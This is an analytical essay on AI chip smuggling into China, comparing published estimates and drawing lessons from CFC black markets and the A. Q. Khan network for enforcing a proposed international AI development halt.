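The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Juniewicz took most of her assumptions from CNAS. For 2024 she used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. She treats the number of dealers as lognormal, meaning that most values are fairly low but a long tail stretches upward. If sales per dealer follow the same kind of curve, the middle value of each range is the square root of its two ends multiplied together:

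√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 dealers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,600 chips per dealer

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer. Juniewicz guesses that dealers handle 82 percent of the trade (with a range of 57 to 96 percent), which raises the total from 120,000 to about 146,000 chips (120,000 ÷ 0.82). A few very large dealers would raise average sales to about 2,700 chips per dealer and the total to nearly 250,000.

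The range for sales per dealer is the weakest part of the estimate. CNAS used the average it found in news reports, about 200 chips a year, as the bottom of its range. It had seen reports of single deals involving thousands of chips, and thought journalists might have missed the most professional smugglers. They may have, but the middle of the range is eight times the reported average. At that average, 75 dealers would have sold only 15,000 chips in a year. Dealers may also buy from one another, and if they do, this method counts some chips more than once.

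CNAS did its own search for dealers in December 2024. It found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual banned cards on three Chinese websites. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for cards. If every seller had that much, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

CNAS warns that some listings were probably fake and takes them mainly as evidence that the trade exists.

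There was less reporting on the number of dealers in 2025, so Juniewicz widened that range to between 20 and 200. She also allowed for much larger dealers during the three months without the H20, when Gate of the Era was selling its racks. Over the two years, her estimate from resale has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined estimate is higher and narrower

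Juniewicz averaged the estimates from the two sides, giving more weight to diverted chips because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than this weighting would suggest. A simple average of the two medians, 530,000 for diverted chips and 700,000 for the other side, would be 615,000, and the extra weight on diverted chips should lower it further.

The reason is that she averaged the individual results of the simulation, and both sides have a long upper tail. Suppose each side had only three equally likely results: 200,000, 500,000 and 1.6 million. The median of each would be 500,000. There are nine ways to pair a result from one side with a result from the other, and the averages of these pairs, in thousands, are

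200, 350, 350, 500, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050, 1,600

The median is now 900,000, because one very high result is enough to make a pair's average high. The interval is also narrower, because the extremes have become rarer. Each side alone had a one in three chance of giving 200,000, but both do so in only one pair out of nine.

Epoch AI's report doesn't state the weights. If both sides are lognormal and diverted chips get 60 percent of the weight, the average has a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published result.

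This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. If both sides were always off in the same direction by a similar amount, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly related. One side rests mainly on indictments and customs records and the other on interviews with dealers, but five deals appear on both lists and much of the evidence comes from the same newspapers. Juniewicz accounted for this problem within the resale side by linking the three parts of 2025, so that adding them wouldn't make the total for the year look too certain. The published interval would probably be wider if she had linked the two sides as well.

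### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The earlier CNAS estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. They modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities for the dealers described above. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. Three such companies that each bought 30,000 chips and diverted 70 percent would add 63,000 chips to the year's total.

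Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route mattered, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that their whole approach was wrong. They published in June 2025, before the allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed became public. Both involve very large direct orders, so the second route now looks more important than they thought. But they also expected their numbers to be too high in one respect, because they had modelled how smuggling could succeed and paid less attention to how it could fail.

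Estimates like theirs can change quickly. In October 2023, they thought there was a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's report dates this article to April 2025, but Zakaria discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so he must have published it in the few weeks between those charges and Epoch AI's report.

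| Estimate (H100e, with 90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Zakaria counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as an H100. About a third were probably A100s, so Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100e. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. He also added the low ends of the two yearly intervals together, and then the high ends, although both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme. His range for 2025 is surprisingly narrow for a hidden trade. News of the Supermicro charges alone had raised his median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000.

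Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes the smuggled chips were more powerful. Its chip count is only about a quarter higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates combined, but Epoch estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The three estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Zakaria's 2024 figure comes from CNAS, and the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave Juniewicz feedback on her work. All three teams relied on the same few investigations by the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Financial Times and The Information. If those journalists believed brokers who exaggerated their success, all three estimates would be too high.

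Some of that journalism is fairly strong. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee says that reporters from The Information interviewed people from eight separate smuggling networks in 2024, and that each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the eight would have sold at least 16,000 H100s. So smugglers have been found operating on a large enough scale to make the CNAS estimate possible, but reaching it would take the equivalent of about 70 such networks, or much larger sales by the known ones.

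### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips provided about a third of all AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of the estimate's interval and more than half at the high end.

The share is smaller in ChinaTalk's count, partly because Zakaria includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

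| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Smuggled chips are 16 percent of this total, or 25 percent of the chips physically in China. The second row includes Huawei's Ascends, many of which contain the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, so it overstates what China could make without foreign help. Rental is larger than smuggling, but the estimate of it is almost as uncertain. The new American rule could end much of it. If Chinese companies lost all of it, the smuggled share would rise from 16 to 25 percent even with no additional smuggling.

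In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tries to check the total by estimating how much computing power China uses. He estimates that running AI models for Chinese companies and their users keeps 237,000 H100e busy. He divides that number by 55 percent to allow for idle time, adds 128,000 H100e for training, and divides the sum by 20 percent to allow for chips that are in transit, in reserve or waiting for work. This gives 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as Zakaria's total.

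The match is weak evidence that the smuggling estimate is right. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last step, which would give between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100e, and the gap between those totals is several times the whole smuggling estimate. He also seems to allow for idle chips twice. If only 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment, dividing the work directly by 20 percent would give about 1.4 million H100e.

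### Is the trade negligible or decisive?

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware in October 2026 that recent court cases involved less than 0.5 percent of controlled products. That may well be true of the court cases. The specific shipments in the American cases on Epoch AI's list total roughly 33,000 H100e, about 0.15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But court cases would cover the whole trade only if investigators caught every smuggler.

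The size of the world's supply is better support for Nvidia's conclusion. Even 660,000 H100e was only about 3 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, comparable to what one American developer, xAI, had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says smuggling is unlikely to provide the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies. The 3 percent is also out of date because supply has kept growing, and smugglers would have to keep expanding to maintain their share. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of one family of chips, the TPUs that Broadcom helps Google make, reached 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

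CNAS takes the opposite view, that smuggling "significantly undermines" the American controls. It argues in part that smuggled chips are much better for training than legal imports such as the H20. CNAS therefore estimated that smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, compared with 6 percent of its capacity for running models. The ranges are very wide, 1 to 40 percent and 1 to 30 percent respectively. Corvino's figures also support CNAS's view. If China's developers need only about 128,000 H100e for training, a fifth of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could meet the entire need.

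A small share of the total can also matter a lot if it goes to a company that can train major AI models. DeepSeek has reportedly used thousands of smuggled Blackwells, and six people said the chips were for training its next major model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Three thousand B200s would be only about 1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total. At the optimistic speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could finish a training run of 10^25 operations, about the size of GPT-4's, in 16 days.

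So the two sides disagree less about the number of chips than about what smuggling would have to achieve to matter. Smuggling has almost certainly not let China match the United States in total computing power, but it may have let a few Chinese developers train models that they otherwise would have had to train abroad or couldn't have trained at all. Researchers can't tell how often that happened without knowing who bought the chips, which none of the three models covers. If the chips went to hundreds of universities and small companies in lots of 200 or 300, they helped China's leading developers much less than one might assume from the total.

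### Estimates for 2026

No public estimate for 2026 is as detailed as Epoch AI's for 2024 and 2025. Juniewicz was unsure whether smuggling would grow, because the US government had loosened its rules on paper and investigators had broken up several large operations. Black-market prices later rose, but that doesn't settle whether smuggling grew.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4 percent of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Nobody has checked this scenario assumption against the year's cases. The institute calculates that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as China, an advantage that smuggling would reduce.

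If American buyers got the entire planned output of 6.9 million chips, China would gain the equivalent of about 220,000. Because China has few other sources, smuggling in another 276,000 chips of average quality, or 4 percent of the planned output, would more than double its gain and cut the American advantage from 31 times to about 13 times.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure for smuggling over several years. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, not counting chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The firm tracks how many chips Nvidia makes and where they go, so its estimate depends less on court cases and dealers. But it hasn't published a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the power figure to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if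 all were H200s.

Those numbers are equivalent to between 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100s, well above Epoch AI's upper limit. They are based on the assumption that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. A working data centre also needs power for the rest of each server and for cooling, which roughly doubles the power needed per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes that power, SemiAnalysis's estimate would fall to the equivalent of between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100s. The lower figure would fit within Epoch AI's range, and smuggling during 2026 could account for some of the remaining difference.

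## Black markets under existing global bans: CFCs and nuclear equipment

No government has tried to enforce a worldwide halt on AI development, but nearly all of them have joined treaties against ozone-destroying refrigerants and the spread of nuclear weapons. Black markets arose despite both treaties. In the 1990s smugglers sold tens of thousands of tonnes of banned refrigerant in the United States and Europe. From the late 1980s a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, sold equipment for making bomb fuel to at least three governments. The refrigerant trade better shows how a ban affects the market for a common industrial good, and the Khan network shows how much harm a few sales can do.

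### Staggered deadlines and CFC smuggling

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners worldwide. They break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to stop making them first. The European Union banned most production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. China's output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). The agency is a campaign group whose investigators posed as buyers to learn how the trade worked.

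Millions of American cars still needed CFCs after the deadline, and a tax on the chemicals made legal supplies more expensive. A kilogram that cost $2 in China could sell for $15 in Europe and $30 in the United States, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. One shipping container could bring a profit of $250,000. Two to four smuggled H100 servers would fit in a van and, allowing for inflation, would earn about as much today if each cost $280,000 and resold for 1.5 to 2 times that price.

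Smugglers relied on legal trade for cover. Some declared their cargo as passing through Florida to Latin America, then sold it in the United States. Others labelled cylinders of CFCs as a legal refrigerant and put a row of genuine cylinders by the container door. The protocol also allowed trade in recycled CFCs, which customs officers couldn't easily tell from new ones. In 1995 a British company got a European licence to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which was still making new CFCs and had little reason to recycle old ones.

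Taifun, a German company, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, from China over three years. It told customers the chemicals came from German military stockpiles. A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the contents tested and learned they were too pure to have been recycled. CFCs that cost $2 per kilogram in China sold for $35 as recycled material, so Taifun could have made about $21 million on the CFCs alone, before other expenses. Its director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000.

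Estimates of the illegal CFC trade vary about as widely as those for AI chips. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* describes one of the better methods. The Dehon Group, which had about a third of Europe's CFC business, used its market share to estimate total sales and then subtracted the legal supply. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a feasibility study for the Montreal Protocol's members, drew on seizures, market surveys and talks with smugglers.

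| Place and period | Estimated smuggling | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 tonnes in total | US authorities, cited by the Environmental Investigation Agency |
| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 tonnes | Down To Earth |
| World, mid-1990s | Up to 20,000 tonnes a year | Brack and colleagues |
| World, mid-1990s | Up to 38,000 tonnes a year | UNODC |
| World, about 2006 | 7,000–14,000 tonnes a year | Brack and colleagues |
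| East Asia, 2006–10 | 3,660 tonnes a year | UNODC |

UNODC calculated the last figure by dividing average seizures of 183 tonnes a year by an assumed seizure rate of 5 percent. The figure includes some HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses.

### Why the CFC trade declined

The United States set up a task force of police, customs and environmental officials in 1995 to combat CFC smuggling. Between 1998 and mid-2003 it secured 119 convictions and guilty pleas, prison terms totalling 76 years, and $70 million in fines and restitution, but it seized relatively little of the smuggled CFCs. Welch (2017), in *HFC Smuggling*, reports that agents caught more than 500 tons in the operation's first full year, about 6 percent of the more than 9,000 tons that may have been entering the country annually. Officials acknowledged that they were stopping only a fraction, according to the Minnesota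 Daily's *Government cracks down CFC smuggling*.

Smuggling into the United States and Europe nevertheless declined by the end of the decade. Brack and colleagues credit better enforcement, tighter rules on trade and use, and falling demand. Prosecutions can deter smugglers even when agents seize few goods, and demand fell as old air conditioners were scrapped. Smuggling then grew in developing countries, where the protocol's first limits had taken effect in 1999. The Philippines, India, Indonesia and Thailand all seized illegal shipments, and most of the chemicals came from China.

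The next large fall came when China stopped production. A fund financed by rich countries paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years ahead of the deadline, and only one small plant remained. UNODC considers this the main reason CFC smuggling shrank. By July 2016 the fund had approved more than $3.3 billion for projects across the developing world, according to Welch.

CFC smuggling seems to have declined roughly in step with lawful production. The upper estimate for the mid-1990s was about 20 percent of legal trade, and Brack and colleagues still put the share at 10 to 20 percent in 2006. World production of CFCs had fallen from about 160,000 tonnes in 1997 to 70,000 in 2004. If those estimates are right, enforcement did little to reduce the share of legal supply that was diverted, and the black market shrank mainly because there was less to divert. This evidence is limited because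 the 2006 estimate of smuggled tonnage is based on an assumed share of the legal market.

Some CFCs remained on sale after the factories closed. UNODC suggests that traders had stockpiled them or that secret plants were making more. Chinese authorities did find several secret plants.

### The CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018, eight years after the worldwide ban took effect, scientists reported that somebody was apparently still making CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so its concentration should have been falling slowly, but it was falling even more slowly than expected.

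Two monitoring stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, helped locate the source. They recorded a spike in CFC-11 whenever polluted air blew over them, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined these readings with weather data and used computer models of how pollution travels to work out where the emissions must have come from.

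Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Most of that rise came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, and it made up 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. Stations on other continents detected no similar rise, but they couldn't observe every region, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

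The use of CFC-11 was known locally. When investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies, 18 confirmed using it. Environmental officials in Shandong had warned in 2016 that foam makers were still using large amounts of illegally produced CFC-11. This use did not show up in the protocol's reporting system because that system relied on governments to report what happened in their countries.

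After the exposure, China began a nationwide crackdown. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). They had been about 7,200 tonnes before the rise and presumably peaked at around 14,000. Most of the violation was stopped in less than two years, though discovering it had taken more than five.

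The total damage is harder to measure. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* attributes between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of emissions from 2012 to 2019 to illegal production and use in China. The measured increase fits the low end better. If eastern China's 7,000 tonnes a year were half of the worldwide rise, the full rise would be 14,000 tonnes a year, or 112,000 tonnes over eight years, with only half of it traceable to eastern China.

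### The Khan network

Nuclear smuggling has involved far fewer customers. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. One way to enrich uranium is to spin it as a gas in thousands of fast centrifuges, which gradually separate out the lighter atoms that sustain a chain reaction. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and supplier names home to Pakistan and used them to build the country's enrichment programme.

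The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars all members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The other members may still enrich uranium for power stations, subject to inspection. Pakistan never joined, so Khan could use contacts and equipment from its weapons programme, outside the treaty, to supply countries within it.

His network began supplying Iran with drawings and centrifuge parts in about 1987. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network collapsed. Libya was the most ambitious customer. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for 10,000 of a better model. It also received drawings of a nuclear weapon. The network offered to help Iraq in 1990, but Iraq suspected a trap. Investigators have never confirmed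 a fourth customer.

Khan's associates bought or made the parts in several countries and gathered many of them in Dubai. A Malaysian factory made thousands of precision components and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical parts, and a South African company built a system of pipes to feed gas through Libya's centrifuges. Swiss and German engineers also took part. Few of these suppliers made anything obviously part of a bomb programme, and splitting up the work helped conceal its purpose.

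Western spies, including informants inside Khan's network, uncovered the operation. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over documents about its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The network had been selling for about 16 years.

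The Khan network made few sales, but they had large effects. Iran based its first generation of centrifuges on Khan's design, and North Korea later revealed an enrichment plant. Libya had money and thousands of parts but never built a working plant, evidently because it lacked engineers who could run the equipment.

### Five differences that affect enforcement

| | CFCs | Nuclear centrifuges | AI chips |
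|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many, including about ten large companies in one Chinese province | A few enrichment programmes, but many possible makers of parts | A handful of companies at the key stages |
| Ease of making them | Fairly easy for a chemical plant | Hard, though good workshops can make many parts | Impossible outside a few very advanced factories |
| Lawful uses that provide cover | Old equipment, recycled gas and exports | Nuclear power, and other industrial uses for the parts | Most of the AI industry, unless the ban covers all chips |
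| Detectable signal | Gas that stays in the air for decades | Traces of uranium, mostly detectable on site | Heat and power use, which are clear only at large sites |
| Harm from a small leak | Roughly proportional to the amount | Possibly a nuclear weapon | Depends on how many chips work together |

AI chips are easier to control at the factory than CFCs or nuclear equipment. A foam supplier can apparently make CFC-11 in secret, and Khan could order centrifuge parts from a company that didn't know what they were for, but no ordinary workshop can make an H100. Because chip production is so concentrated, a treaty has a good chance of stopping new supplies, but this doesn't help find the millions of chips already in use.

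The lawful trade in chips offers smugglers much better cover than the centrifuge trade. A government can ask why anybody outside the nuclear industry wants a centrifuge, but under a monitored-use halt, hospitals, banks and shops would have good reasons to want AI chips, as garages once did for CFCs. Sales below MIRI's 16-chip threshold could provide the kind of cover that recycled CFCs gave Taifun.

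The CFC-11 case is encouraging for detecting violations in general, but not for detecting chips. Scientists could measure the illegal emissions from another country, years after they began, without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, and a thousand H100s would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, which is less than many ordinary factories use. Inspectors would therefore depend on the kinds of evidence that exposed Khan, such as informants, purchase records and intercepted shipments. His network lasted 16 years despite the attention of several intelligence agencies, and a forbidden training run could be over in days.

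Small leaks matter less for CFCs than for nuclear weapons. The world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, according to Welch, so even 38,000 smuggled tonnes were only 3.5 percent of a year's use before the treaty. Paul Fraser, an Australian atmospheric scientist, still warned that smuggling could directly affect the ozone layer's recovery, according to Down To Earth's *CFCs black market* (2000). But the harm rises gradually with each tonne, and the ozone layer can recover despite some cheating. A nuclear weapons ban can't tolerate even a small leak, because a country that diverts enough uranium for one bomb has defeated the ban's purpose.

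AI chips fall between CFCs and nuclear equipment. Ten thousand hidden chips scattered among a thousand offices would be a nuisance, like smuggled CFCs, but the same chips in one building could reach the treaty's training limit in little more than a day. That would be a catastrophe only if the resulting model were dangerous enough, and many models of that size already exist.

### Why MIRI compares chips to nuclear weapons

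In a post about countries that refuse to join a halt, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says adherence should ideally be at least as strong as adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat countries that defy a ban. In a separate discussion of covert projects, a reader asked what would stop a drug cartel from building a superintelligence. The team replied that the problem was "similar to existing WMD non-proliferation problems" and that governments would crack down hard on chip smuggling.

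If one superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI argues, even a small leak of chips could be fatal, and governments would have reason to use much harsher measures than they used against CFC smugglers. Few people know how to train the most advanced models, so a buyer with chips but no experts might get no further than Libya did with its centrifuges.

North Korea, however, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, endured severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has so far survived that failure, but MIRI argues that a single AI project outside the agreement could cause human extinction. A halt that worked only as well as the treaty would therefore fail by MIRI's own standard. Its researchers propose stronger enforcement than the treaty's, up to destroying a country's AI infrastructure.

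The nuclear comparison also understates how many chips governments would have to find. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, centrifuges weren't spread across thousands of private companies, as AI chips are. MIRI's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, or 0.05 to 2.3 percent of the roughly 22 million H100e that Epoch AI's estimates imply existed at the end of 2025. A leak of that size would be tolerable for CFCs, but 10,000 H100e in one place could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in 12 days.

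Hidden chips wear out, unlike highly enriched uranium, which lasts practically forever. If a treaty stopped new supplies, the hidden stock would shrink, much as demand for CFCs shrank when old air conditioners broke down. MIRI's author also relies on chips wearing out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that would take.

The CFC treaty is also a model for getting countries to cooperate. Rich countries paid China to close its CFC factories early, which probably did more to reduce smuggling than seizing a few hundred tonnes a year. MIRI proposes similar incentives, including help with the cost of monitoring and access to the coalition's computers for approved work.

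## Would a universal ban cut off the supply?

A ban that every chip-making country enforced could probably keep most new AI chips away from smugglers, because so few companies can make them. It would do much less about existing chips. The chips in existence at the end of 2026 will have about as much computing power as 50 to 60 million H100s, and a secret developer would need only a tiny fraction of those chips.

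### The argument that supply would dry up

Smugglers in the known cases relied on three things. First, someone had to buy the chips in an ordinary sale, as Hsu did from Lenovo and Company-1 did from Supermicro. Second, the chips had to reach a place where police would not interfere, such as Shenzhen, where dealers could sell them because China has no law against it. Third, factories had to keep making chips so that smugglers could restock and offer newer models such as the B200.

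A treaty that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would cover all three.

| Country | What it has | What it could do under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, most other chip designers, and Micron's memory | Open sales records and block unapproved first sales |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | Let inspectors count the processors |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, the main HBM makers | Let inspectors count the memory stacks |
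| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Refuse machines to undeclared factories |
| China | The largest known black market, and its own chip industry | Arrest dealers and open its factories |

Anyone trying to make modern AI chips in secret would need to replace nearly all of these suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes most AI processors on versions of a single manufacturing process, and probably only two or three plants can run it.

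Inspectors could also compare counts. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests putting cameras in the factories and spot-checking the number of parts at each stage. If a packaging plant received 10,000 processors and shipped 9,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask to see the other 1,000. They would also need to examine those 1,000, since a corrupt manager could record good chips as defective.

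The draft treaty is stricter about factory equipment than about chips. Members could normally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. A factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country had left the treaty, whereas a chip is useful for a few years.

The argument that a universal ban would cut off the supply is weakest for China's own chips. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without ASML's most advanced machines, so the Dutch government couldn't stop production by withholding those machines. Only the Chinese government can let inspectors into SMIC.

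China claims Taiwan and would probably object to the island signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### The chips that already exist

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is close to the 22 million implied by its smuggling study. The total had tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported growth of 2.6 times in a year. The stock at the end of 2026 should therefore be somewhere between

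20 million × 2.6 = 52 million H100e

20 million × 3 = 60 million H100e

This projection is rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Most of the stock would be easy to find. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else owned the other 29 percent, about 6 million H100e. If 500,000 of those went missing, that would be about one in 12.

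Chips that nobody has switched on would be much harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. That leaves 4 to 8 million H100e in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centres. A chip in a box gives off no heat and uses no electricity, so satellites and power records can't reveal it. Inspectors would have to work from shipping records and open the boxes, which Nvidia had trouble doing at Megaspeed.

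Chip owners would also know about a treaty well in advance. Governments would need months or years to negotiate it, and the draft then allows 120 days for gathering up the clusters. Chinese companies used a much shorter warning to stockpile memory in 2024. Chip owners could use the time to record sales to buyers who don't exist, report working chips as broken, or send chips to a country outside the treaty.

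Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the treaty takes effect, and to send staff to the largest data centres on the first day so that nobody can remove chips. To encourage owners to cooperate, governments could buy their chips, including broken ones, or let them keep the chips in a monitored building with cheap electricity. An ordinary business would have little to gain by hiding its chips, but a company that wanted to train a forbidden model would still have a reason to.

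Bribery would be a constant risk. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million, so someone hiding that many could afford to offer an inspector several years' salary. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each check independently, so an owner would have to deceive or corrupt both.

### Chips hidden by a government

Those safeguards assume that the local authorities want to find the chips. If a government is hiding its own, its police won't search for them, and foreigners have fewer ways to look. Scher and colleagues rated how useful various methods would be to foreign inspectors:

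| Method | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | Not useful | Not useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
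| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The rating for sales records looks too high. Lenovo's records would have shown Hsu's first chips with an American user, and Supermicro's would have shown Company-1's servers in Southeast Asia. A government could create false buyers more easily than Hsu did, because it controls the company register and the customs service.

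Inspections can find small clusters only if inspectors know where to look. The draft treaty would allow challenge inspections, in which one member demands to see a suspicious site in another, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team envisages these happening within 24 hours. A thousand H100s fill only 125 servers, which a government could load onto trucks in that time. Removing the wiring and cooling equipment would be harder, and inspectors who found that equipment without any servers would have good reason to keep looking.

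Military sites may be the best places to hide chips. To make the treaty acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, the draft allows more automated monitoring of their data centres and gives foreign inspectors less access. The United States and China would each have reason to suspect the other of using this exception to cheat.

Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against a government that cheats. A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might believe that the project could kill everyone. But a government can choose staff who don't believe this, and threaten those who do.

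### Is MIRI's estimate of the leak realistic?

MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, which is at most 2.3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers got about 3 percent past American export controls. MIRI therefore expects a worldwide search to miss fewer chips than the controls did, though the difference is small at the top of its range.

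The two percentages measure different failures. Smugglers had to divert chips from new sales, and the Americans trying to stop them had little help from China. Treaty inspectors would have China's help if Beijing complied, but they would have to account for every chip sold over several years.

If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, and American sales records wouldn't show where they were. Even if no other chips evaded the ban, inspectors would have to find about a quarter of these to reduce the hidden supply to 500,000 H100e, and more than 98 percent to reduce it to 10,000.

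Finding a quarter of the chips seems quite achievable. The owners broke no Chinese law by buying them, so they had little reason to hide them from Chinese police, and many of the chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. Finding 98 percent would be remarkable in any country, so the low end of MIRI's guess looks much too optimistic. The high end depends heavily on Beijing.

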